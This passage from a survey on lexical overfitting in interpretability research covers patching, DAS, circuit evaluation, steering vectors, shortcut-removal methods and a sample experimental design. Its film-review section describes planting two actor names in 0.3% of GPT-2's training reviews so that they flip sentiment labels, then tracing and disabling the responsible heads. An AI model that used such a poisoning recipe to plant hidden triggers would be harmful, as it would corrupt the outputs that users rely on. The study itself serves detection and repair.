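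2. If so, does the part that the researchers located still cause the behaviour?
3. If not, does that part predict where the model goes wrong?

A lexically disjoint test can't assess a method when the model fails on the new words, but those failures are useful for the last question.

### One attention head, three verdicts

Suppose a researcher patches Kumon and Yanaka's pair "The man knows who the teacher liked" and "The man knows that the teacher liked". An attention head at "liked" turns out to make a full stop more likely and "her" less likely. The researcher then tries 100 sentences with other fillers, such as "The man knows what the teacher liked". Depending on the results, the verdict could be:

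- The mechanism is general. The model correctly prefers the full stop in 95 of the new sentences, and patching the head has as much effect as before.
- The method overfitted. The model gets 95 sentences right, but patching the head does nothing, so some other part must handle the new fillers.
- The model uses a shortcut. It gets only ten sentences right, and the head responds only to "who".

The last verdict needs more support, since a model could fail on "what" for many reasons. If it really relies on "who", it should also make the opposite mistake when "who" is present but the gap is already closed:

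| Sentence | Correct next word | Expected if the model relies on "who" |
|---|---|---|
| The man knows who the teacher liked | . | . |
| The man knows that the teacher liked | her | her |
| The man knows what the teacher liked | . | her |
| The man knows who liked | her | . |

Disabling the head should then remove the wrong full stop after "who liked". If the model's errors don't follow this pattern, the head doesn't explain them and the cause remains unknown.

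Apparent overfitting could also arise because the model handles "who" and "what" by different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. A circuit is a set of components and connections that should reproduce a behaviour when the rest of the network is disabled. In only 43 of 136 pairs of variants did each variant's circuit work on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven pairs neither did.

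The researcher could therefore run a new search on "what" sentences and test the part it finds on "who" sentences. If that part works for both, the model had a general mechanism that the first search missed. If the part from each search works only for its own word, the model may have two mechanisms, or both searches may have overfitted.

Huang, Tao and colleagues found that a located part of a model can predict its failures (*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, 2025). On the "John and Mary" task, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B fell from 98% to 83% when the names came from another language. Huang and colleagues had used DAS on familiar names to find where the model represents which of the two names is the answer. They copied this representation from each new prompt into prompts that the model had answered correctly, and predicted that the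 model would get the new prompt right if the output changed as it should. These predictions had an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's own confidence and 0.607 for a probe at the last token. The advantage was small or absent on exam questions, where much less is known about the mechanism.

A component can predict a model's behavior without contributing to it, though. In experiments by Li and colleagues, two types of attention head that tracked nesting were more common in models that applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings. Removing the attention pattern of one type lowered accuracy on those strings, as expected. Removing that of the other type raised accuracy, so those heads had been interfering with the rule whose use they predicted.

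### Actor names in film reviews

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a lexical shortcut in a model before tracing it, so they knew in advance what they should find. They trained GPT-2 to label film reviews as positive or negative. In 72 of the 24,862 training reviews (about 0.3%), they replaced an actor's name with one of two chosen names, one of which appeared only in positive reviews and the other only in negative ones.

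That was enough to change the model's judgements. It correctly labelled 84% of positive test reviews and 70% of negative ones with the original names, but only 54% and 33% with the misleading name. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model got every review with a misleading name wrong. Even when names appeared in just 0.1% of reviews and matched their usual label only 80% of the time, they lowered accuracy by four percentage points.

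Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to find the components responsible. This version of activation patching controls which later components receive the altered activation. They compared the planted name with random names of the same length and gender. Head 11.2 had the largest direct effect on the label, followed by heads 10.10 and 10.6. Head 11.2 attended more to the planted name than to random names, and its output favoured the associated label. The information it used came mainly from MLP blocks at the name's position, especially the first block.

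Eshuijs and colleagues describe this as a premature decision. It happens late in the network, in heads in the last two of GPT-2's 12 layers, but early in the text, because the activation at a name can't depend on anything after it. If a review says "starring Morgan Freeman but I dozed off", the vector at "Freeman" contains nothing about dozing off, yet the heads already extract a label from it.

Head-based Token Attribution (HTA) uses this to trace a decision back to input words. It first selects the heads whose outputs most strongly favour one label over the other. The score for the word at position i is then a sum over these heads:

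HTA(i) = Σ A(i) × LD(x(i) W)

Here A(i) is the head's attention weight from the last position to position i, x(i) is the residual stream at position i before the head's layer, and W is the matrix that determines what the head would copy from there. LD is the difference between the two label logits that this copied vector would produce. If a head gives "Freeman" 60% of its attention and the copied vector produces a difference of 5 logits towards "positive", the head contributes 0.6 × 5 = 3 to the word's score. A word with 5% of the attention and a difference of −2 gets −0.1.

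HTA needs one pass through the model, while LIME, a common alternative that removes words and measures how the output changes, needed 3,000. Both distinguished planted names from random ones well, but HTA left a wider gap between their scores, which makes it easier to choose a threshold. HTA can mislead when a model reads the text properly. If the model combines what it has read at the final full stop, HTA will give the full stop a high score, even though it isn't a shortcut.

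Switching off the selected heads had these effects on accuracy:

| Review | Name | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Original | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Positive | Misleading | 62.9% | 81.4% |
| Positive | Helpful | 97.7% | 89.4% |
| Negative | Original | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Negative | Misleading | 31.6% | 61.8% |
| Negative | Helpful | 88.7% | 74.8% |

The average accuracy loss from a misleading name fell from 30 to 6 percentage points. Accuracy with the original names hardly changed, so the model didn't need these heads for ordinary reviews. This is strong evidence that the model used the shortcut and that the heads produced most of its effect. Some of the effect remained in negative reviews, perhaps because other heads took over. Shortcuts that a model learns from natural text may be spread over more components than a shortcut based on a single planted name.

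### Variable names in causal reasoning

A model can depend on particular words even if no single component or direction is responsible. In *Vernier*, Yu (2026) replaced the variable names in questions about cause and effect with placeholders. One question gives the probability that an alarm rings if a husband sets it. The altered version calls the husband "X2" and the alarm "X3", but the numbers and the correct answer stay the same.

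On CRASS, which asks what would have happened if something had been different, placeholders lowered accuracy by 27 to 40 percentage points in six models. On e-CARE, which asks about everyday causes and effects, the loss was 20 to 24 points. On CLadder, the source of the alarm example, the loss was small and, even with larger samples, not clearly different from zero. But the models answered only 54% to 63% of CLadder's yes-or-no questions correctly with the original names, so they had little accuracy above chance to lose.

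The large losses also don't prove that the models used an illegitimate shortcut. CLadder questions include the relevant probabilities, but everyday questions often depend on what the words mean. If someone asks what would have happened if a child had touched a fire, replacing "fire" with "X2" removes the reason to expect a burn.

Yu argues that the models still have the information they need but read it out differently when the names are missing. Part of the evidence comes from a CLadder experiment that copied the activation at the last token of the original question into the run on the placeholder version, at a layer about 80% of the way through Qwen2.5 7B. The model then gave the same answer as on the original question 97% of the time, compared with 68.5% when the activation came from an unrelated question. This shows that the activation carries the answer, but not that the placeholder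 version contained the necessary information, because the patch supplied it from the original.

Yu calculated the average difference between activations for original and placeholder questions and added this single direction to the placeholder runs, but accuracy did not change. More flexible linear corrections lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on placeholder questions from 54% to 48%. A small non-linear network, tried at four depths, didn't close the accuracy gap between original and placeholder questions either. The best correction of any kind reduced the gap on CRASS only from 34 points to 31.

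Retraining worked better. Yu trained a small set of added weights on both versions of CLadder questions, with a penalty for giving different answers to the two. The gap on CRASS fell from 34 to 25 points in Qwen2.5 7B and from 40 to 31 in Llama 3.1 8B, although neither model was trained on CRASS. Training on both versions without the penalty did about as well or better, so the varied names seem to matter most. The gap on e-CARE barely changed in Qwen2.5 14B. Phi-3, the smallest of the six models, hardly improved on either dataset.

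The patching and retraining results suggest that the difference between the two versions varies from question to question, so a fixed correction can't remove it. That variation, rather than a flaw in the search method, would explain a failure to find a single "variable name" direction.

### Training data that favour a shortcut or a rule

*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) works out when a very small transformer learns a general rule instead of a shortcut. In the paper's task, a trigger token appears twice in a sequence of otherwise irrelevant tokens, and the model has to predict what follows the second trigger by copying what followed the first. An induction head does this by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token after it.

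In the training sequences, the number of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger always equals the number between the token to copy and the second trigger. If that number is three, the second trigger is at position 9 and the token to copy is at position 5, halfway along. A model can therefore get every training example right by copying from the halfway point, without looking for the trigger. In a test sequence with one irrelevant token in the first stretch and five in the second, the second trigger is still at position 9, but the token to copy is at position 3.

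Kawata and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on how varied the lengths are. If q(ℓ) is the share of training sequences in which each stretch has ℓ irrelevant tokens, the relevant measure is the max-sum ratio:

R = (largest value of q(ℓ)/ℓ) / (sum of q(ℓ)/ℓ over all lengths)

R is 1 if every stretch has three tokens, about 0.27 if lengths from three to eight are equally common, and about 0.20 if lengths from 13 to 18 are. The model learns the general rule when R is below a certain threshold, and fails on some sequences with unequal stretches when R is above a second threshold of similar size.

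Training on sequences of one length strengthens a link between two particular positions. Training on many lengths spreads this effect across many pairs of positions, but every sequence still strengthens the general link between a trigger and its earlier occurrence. R compares the strongest positional link with the general link.

The thresholds are also inversely proportional to the number of different triggers, because each sequence strengthens the general link for only one trigger. Adding trigger words without varying the positions therefore makes the general rule harder to learn. Longer sequences help, but they take more compute.

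The wrong answers fit this explanation, because models trained on a narrow range of lengths often copied the token halfway through the test sequence, as the positional shortcut would. The proof covers a single layer after one large training step on each of two weight matrices. The model's input also includes the identity of each previous token, which is part of what an induction head would otherwise have to compute. A three-layer transformer with ordinary training showed the same trend, but the transition was more gradual.

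The trained weights contained both links, and their relative strength determined what the model did. An analyst could therefore find a real positional shortcut in a model that mostly follows the general rule. To call the shortcut the model's mechanism, the analyst would have to show that it controls the output when the two rules disagree.

### A circuit that works where its explanation fails

The explanation of a model part can be wrong even if the part keeps working on new inputs. Earlier work on GPT-2 small described a circuit of 26 attention heads for the "John and Mary" task. In this account, the circuit finds the names in the prompt, rules out any name that appears twice and outputs the remaining one.

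Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried prompts on which this algorithm should fail. In one kind, the opening clause about John and Mary continues with "Mary was happy", and only then does a new sentence begin "John gave a drink to". Both names now appear twice, so ruling out repeated names leaves no answer. The table gives the average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one:

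| Occurrences of the right name | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain. This was a side effect of how researchers test a circuit, which is to isolate it by replacing the signals on all other paths with averages. Only the repetition of "John" could still reach the heads that detect duplicates, so the circuit always suppressed the wrong answer. In the full model, one of the heads involved divided its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary".

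Nainani and colleagues then searched for the circuits that the model uses on the new prompts. They found the same 26 heads and all 110 original connections, plus ten more for each extra "Mary". Their conclusion that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well is fair for the heads, but the three-step algorithm doesn't explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. The order of the names seems to matter, since the model's logit difference was about 2.8 when the right name came first and 1.2 when it came second.

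Checking only whether the circuit gives the right answer would have missed this. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) instead compared the original circuit with the model separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. The circuit matched the model's answer on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Guessing between the two possible answers would have matched half of the errors. When they replaced the signals left out of the circuit with signals from other prompts instead of averages, the circuit matched 40.6% of the errors, but agreement on the correct answers fell to 91.2%.

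Adding 63 combinations of heads and positions raised the share of matched errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on a separate test set, with almost no loss on the correct answers. Random additions of the same kind reached at most 41.3%.

Some of the recovered errors depended on a word that the three-step algorithm ignores. For each of the 137 errors that only the larger circuit reproduced, Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads took from the object (such as "bone" in "gave a bone to") with information from "snack". This restored the right name in 107 cases. The choice between the two names therefore depended partly on the object, although it isn't clear which of its properties mattered.

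## Ways to reduce lexical overfitting

Researchers can reduce lexical overfitting when they choose the data, run the search, score the result and validate it. A remedy at one stage rarely fixes an error from another. For example, DAS can fit the particular nouns in a dataset even when the dataset is perfectly balanced.

### Choosing the data

The simplest remedy is to use several trigger words and output words for each construction. A component tied to one of them should then score poorly on the others. This works best when each trigger word also appears equally often with each answer, as "who" and "that" do here:

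| Sentence | Next word |
|---|---|
| The man knows who the teacher liked | . |
| The man knows who liked | her |
| It was the boy that the teacher liked | . |
| The man knows that the teacher liked | her |

A direction that only distinguished "who" from "that" would get half of these wrong. Swapping base and source, as Kumon and Yanaka do, makes each output word correct equally often but doesn't cause these errors, because if "who" comes before a full stop in the original pair, it still does in the swapped copy.

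Other words in the table are unbalanced, since "the boy" appears only before a full stop. Researchers can detect such imbalances by training a simple classifier on word counts. If it beats chance on held-out sentences, some of the words still predict the answer.

However, balanced sentences are often not minimal pairs. For example, "who the teacher liked" and "who liked" differ in length as well as in whether the gap is still to come. Balancing therefore suits methods that learn from a whole dataset, such as DAS, better than it suits patching. In agreement tasks, full balance is impossible with ordinary nouns, because a form like "authors" is always plural. Coordination can get around this, since "the author and the senator" is plural although neither noun is.

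Varied templates help expose findings that depend on word order or position. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, used a language model to draft paraphrase templates, then checked them by hand and with scripts. The last word had to stay the same, the two members of a pair could differ only in the studied words, and the template could not contain words that gave away the answer.

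One test for an agreement task placed phrases such as "the song the ministers admire" inside longer sentences, for example after "The novel records that". This is a weak test because it moves the subject but preserves the order of the words that matter. A test for another task was more demanding because it reworded the phrase itself, changing "students who loved" to "students fond of".

Testing on natural sentences can show whether a result depends on the oddness of templates. Natural sentences work best as a final check, because researchers can't control which words occur together in them. Someone also has to write the other half of each minimal pair, and rare constructions are hard to find.

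### Balancing groups before subtracting averages

Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing the two groups by class when building a steering vector from the difference between their averages, so that the answer label cancels out, but they did not test this. It is easy to balance the inputs and leave the model's answers unbalanced, as happened with their own vector, where both groups contained only contradiction items.

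To cancel the label, researchers need right and wrong answers for both kinds of item:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction items | "contradiction" | "entailment" |
| Entailment items | "entailment" | "contradiction" |

Suppose a right answer adds r to the activation and writing "contradiction" adds c. In the top row alone, the difference between right and wrong answers is r + c. Weighting all four groups equally gives an average of r + c/2 for right answers and c/2 for wrong answers, so the difference is r.

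The fourth group may be almost empty, because a stronger link between success and label leaves fewer examples that separate the two. The model that Yuan and Vlachos studied, for example, got only about 30 of 11,427 entailment items wrong.

Approximate balance may not be enough either. When Yuan and Vlachos shuffled the success and failure labels at random, the resulting vector still flipped every answer from "entailment" to "contradiction", possibly because they rescaled each vector to a fixed length. If the shuffled groups differ by chance in how often each answer appears, and in little else, rescaling amplifies that small difference to full strength.

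*No Training Wheels* (2025) finds the unwanted direction by subtraction, comparing groups that have the same class but differ in the confounding variable. It then removes that direction from the model's activations. In an agreement study, researchers could compare sentences about authors with sentences about guards, all with plural subjects, to find directions for noun identity. This works only if they know the confounder and have examples in which it varies within a class.

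### Removing the output words from a direction

If a direction v may only be promoting "are" over "is", researchers can remove the part that does so directly. With d = u(are) − u(is), the difference between the two unembedding columns, the cleaned direction is:

v′ = v − (v · d / d · d) d

Adding v′ just before the unembedding no longer changes the logit difference between "is" and "are", except through the final normalization. Any remaining effect on other verbs must come from something else.

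Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, removed the unembedding direction for the word "Imagine" from a vector that makes models explain things by analogy. The vector was the average activation on prompts asking for an analogy minus the average on prompts asking for a literal explanation. At high strengths it made the output collapse, which Xu attributes to "Imagine", a common way to open an analogy. The removal shortened the vector by only 1% to 5%. With the cleaned vector, the rated quality of analogies written by an instruction-tuned, nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model rose from 2.74 to 3.53 out of 5.

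Xu concludes that the vector is mainly semantic, but the small change in length is weak evidence for this. Because the removed part is perpendicular to the rest, a vector that became 1% shorter lost a part 14% as long as the original, and one that became 5% shorter lost a part 31% as long. Xu also removed only one word, so the vector could still have promoted phrases such as "think of". Even the cleaned vector made the scores of Gemma 2 models collapse at strengths of 1.5 and above.

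The projection can also remove real signal. Suppose d = p + w, where p is shared by all plural verbs and w is specific to "are", and the corresponding difference for "has" and "have" is p + w′. Let p, w and w′ be perpendicular unit vectors. The projection turns v = p, a direction that carries only number, into ½p − ½w. The direction's effect on "has" and "have" falls from 1 to ½, even though v had no component specific to "are".

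In earlier layers, the projection may not fix the problem at all, because later layers can turn a perpendicular signal into a preference for "are". It also doesn't help with a direction that detects the noun "authors".

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) steered models from one software tool to another using either average-difference vectors or directions taken from the unembedding columns for the tools' names. The average-difference vectors worked better in a band of earlier layers, so they must have carried more than a preference for the name's first token. Near the output, the unembedding directions worked better. A late-layer steering effect is therefore poor evidence of anything beyond word promotion unless it exceeds the effect of the unembedding directions.

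### Penalizing entanglement

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes a penalty for use during fine-tuning. At each layer, one linear probe learns the task label and another learns the shortcut. If their weight vectors are w(task) and w(shortcut), entanglement is the absolute cosine between them:

E = | w(task) · w(shortcut) | / ( ‖w(task)‖ ‖w(shortcut)‖ )

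E is 0 when the directions are perpendicular and 1 when they coincide. The regularizer adds a penalty, weighted by 0.1, to the training loss when the last layer's activations along the two directions are correlated.

Singh tested three shortcuts in classifiers with one billion parameters. In two of them, capital letters or a speaker's name gave away the sentiment of a film review. In the third, a hypothesis that shared many words with the premise usually followed from it. During training, the shortcut agreed with the label 99% of the time. The table gives accuracy on test data where it no longer helped:

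| Shortcut | Model | Ordinary training | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | Llama 3.2 1B | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Capital letters | Gemma 3 1B | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Word overlap | Llama 3.2 1B | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Word overlap | Gemma 3 1B | 81.3% | 91.3% |
| Speaker's name | Llama 3.2 1B | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| Speaker's name | Gemma 3 1B | 88.2% | 88.0% |

According to Singh, the penalty helps only when task and shortcut are entangled. Without the penalty, final entanglement was 0.28 and 0.23 for capital letters but below 0.01 for the speaker's name. The evidence is less clear for word overlap. Its entanglement in the plotted training runs was roughly 0.06 to 0.15, about the same range as for the speaker's name, yet the penalty helped with only one of the two.

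The results also need replication, because all four gains are exactly 10.0 points and both losses are exactly 0.2, which would be a remarkable coincidence across different models and tasks.

The penalty changes the model during training to reduce its reliance on a shortcut. It doesn't stop DAS from overfitting when the model is frozen. Researchers could add a similar penalty to the DAS loss to discourage directions that align with a probe for noun identity, but Singh did not test this. Researchers would need labels for every shortcut they wanted to penalize.

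### Removing features by hand

SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut in advance. Marks, Rager and colleagues tested it in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025, first released in 2024) on classifiers that had to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

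The method has four steps:

1. Find the sparse autoencoder features that contribute most to the classifier's decisions.
2. Have a person inspect each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still switched off.

Marks and colleagues judged 55 of 67 features irrelevant in Pythia-70M and 43 of 46 in Gemma-2-2B. They then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among these four groups.

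| Classifier | Pythia, overall | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, overall | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. Removing the same number of randomly chosen features had almost no effect. The evidence for SHIFT is much stronger than for the other search remedies, although it comes from one task and two small models.

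SHIFT needs sparse autoencoders for the model, which take a lot of compute to train, and it can't remove a shortcut that they fail to capture. It also relies on people interpreting features correctly. Features that respond to female-associated language are fairly easy to recognize, but a person could easily keep a feature for the word "authors", thinking it represents plural subjects. Ma and colleagues warn of a similar mistake with features that appear to represent reasoning.

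Like Singh's penalty, SHIFT repairs a classifier. Researchers could use it to reduce lexical overfitting in a probe for grammatical number by switching off the features for particular nouns before training the probe.

### Scoring more than one word

Scoring a set of output words makes the result depend less on any one of them. For two of their agreement tasks, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used about 1,100 pairs of verb forms. They added up the probabilities of the verbs that agree with the subject and subtracted the total for those that don't.

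A pooled score can still depend on one common verb. In the earlier invented example, a patch changed the preference between "is" and "are" but not between "has" and "have". The pooled score, which is the total probability of "are" and "have" minus that of "is" and "has", rose from −0.75 to 0.30. "Is" and "are" contributed 1.10 to this increase, and "has" and "have" contributed −0.05. From the pooled score alone, a reader could wrongly conclude that the patch caused a general switch to plural verbs.

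Researchers can avoid this by calculating ODDS separately for each pair and reporting the lowest score beside the average. Here the two scores are 3.2 and 0. This requires no extra runs of the model, because each run gives the probabilities of all words. Rare verbs will have noisier scores, so a minimum over 1,100 pairs would be of little use, but a few common verbs are enough.

For longer answers, Sun's measures score the whole sequence, though the joint version takes more compute. For trained methods, researchers should report the score on a control task beside the raw score, which means training every direction twice.

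### Validating the finding

Researchers can test whether a finding generalizes beyond its templates by leaving a whole construction out of training and then testing on it. Success on a dissimilar construction is stronger evidence than success on a similar one, because similar constructions can share features. Marks and colleagues found that the features for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause overlapped a lot with those for agreement across a prepositional phrase, but less with those for simple sentences such as "The parents are".

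They also found that early layers mostly process specific tokens. Because their test sentences contained different tokens, they excluded the first third of each circuit from the evaluation. This is reasonable if the claim concerns only the later layers, but it leaves untested the part of each circuit most likely to depend on particular words.

Another approach is to look for components that matter across paraphrases. The spectral method of Zhang, Zhao and colleagues starts with 100 examples of a task, each in five paraphrases. For each example, it calculates how small changes in the model's weights would affect the task loss, and averages the result over the paraphrases. Averaging should partly cancel effects that vary with the wording, while effects common to all the paraphrases remain. The method then uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions that the examples share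 within each layer, and ranks attention heads by their contribution to those directions.

On the "John and Mary" task in GPT-2 small, the ten heads that the spectral method ranked highest all belonged to the known 26-head circuit. A leading method that needs matched pairs of prompts did equally well on the top ten and better on the full ranking. The spectral method finds the heads without such pairs, although the researchers still used them to evaluate the ranking.

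The paraphrases keep the words that carry the contrast, so averaging over them can't remove a dependence on "authors" or "who". The method also scores only the first token when an answer has several, as some country names do. Finding a circuit separately for each set of paraphrases and testing whether it works on the other sets would be a more direct check of consistency.

The same study shows why validation should include other tasks. The two heads that seemed most specialized for agreement raised the logit difference by 0.5 to 0.8 on three agreement tasks. They raised it more, by 0.95 and 2.2, on two tasks about choosing between "he" and "she", so the name "agreement heads" would reflect the task the researchers started with more than what the heads do.

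Finally, researchers can manipulate the part of the model they identified and test the model on an independent benchmark, as Kumon and Yanaka did with BLiMP. They used only sentence pairs with equal numbers of tokens, because a difference in length can itself affect which sentence gets the higher probability. The benchmark should have its own vocabulary and templates, and researchers should apply the same manipulation to randomly chosen heads as a control. Yuan and Vlachos also recommend plotting how often the model gives each answer before and after the intervention, which would show whether a gain comes from favouring one label.

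### A worked design for subject-verb agreement

The following example design tests the claim that a DAS direction carries the grammatical number of the subject. Its sizes and thresholds are only suggestions.

An experimenter can draw up two lists of 60 nouns, A and B, keeping all forms of a noun on the same list. List B should include several irregular plurals, such as "children" and "mice". Each list has 50 subjects and ten distractors, which are the nouns placed between the subject and the verb. Each distractor should appear equally often in the singular and the plural, both with singular subjects and with plural ones. This gives 50 × 10 × 2 = 1,000 minimal pairs per list, or 2,000 examples after swapping base and source. Desai and Nair's DAS scores levelled off at about 2,000 examples.

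**Splits.** Change one thing at a time, then everything together:

| Set | Nouns | Output words | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A | is/are, was/were | The author near the senators |
| Familiar test | A, in new combinations | is/are, was/were | The author near the senators |
| New nouns | B | is/are, was/were | The key near the tables |
| New verbs | A, in new combinations | has/have, does/do | The author near the senators |
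| New structure | A, in new combinations | is/are, was/were | The author that the senators admire |
| All new | B | has/have, does/do | The child that the mice follow |

To make room for the new combinations, researchers should hold back some of the list A pairs from training. They should use some of the held-back pairs to choose the layer, and fix that choice before looking at any test set. They should keep only the pairs for which the intact model chooses the right verb in both sentences, and report how many pairs this excludes.

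The controls include five DAS searches from different random starting points, and five more with "dog" and "give" as the output words. They also include tests at the same site of a random direction, the unembedding difference between "are" and "is", and a patch of the whole activation. A separate check uses pairs such as "The author and the senator" and "The author near the senator", which contain no plural nouns. Failure on these pairs would narrow the claim to subjects with a plural noun.

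A good write-up gives ODDS for each test set and verb pair as a percentage of what a complete transfer would achieve on the same sentences. It includes the lowest verb pair's score as well as the average, and the control-task score beside the real one. It also gives confidence intervals from a bootstrap clustered by noun.

Researchers should decide before training what result would count against the claim. One reasonable rule is that the claim fails if transfer with new nouns is less than half of transfer on the familiar test, with the ratio's whole confidence interval below one half, while the whole-activation patch still works. Suppose the direction transfers 85% on the familiar test and 25% with new nouns, while the patch transfers 92% and 90%. The information about grammatical number is still present at that site, but the direction has fitted the nouns on list A. The same rule applies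 to new verbs, where a drop would mean that the direction had fitted "is", "are", "was" and "were".

A drop only on the new structure would limit the claim to agreement across prepositional phrases. If the whole-activation patch also fails with new nouns, the model must represent their grammatical number somewhere else, so the researcher has to look for another site before judging the direction.
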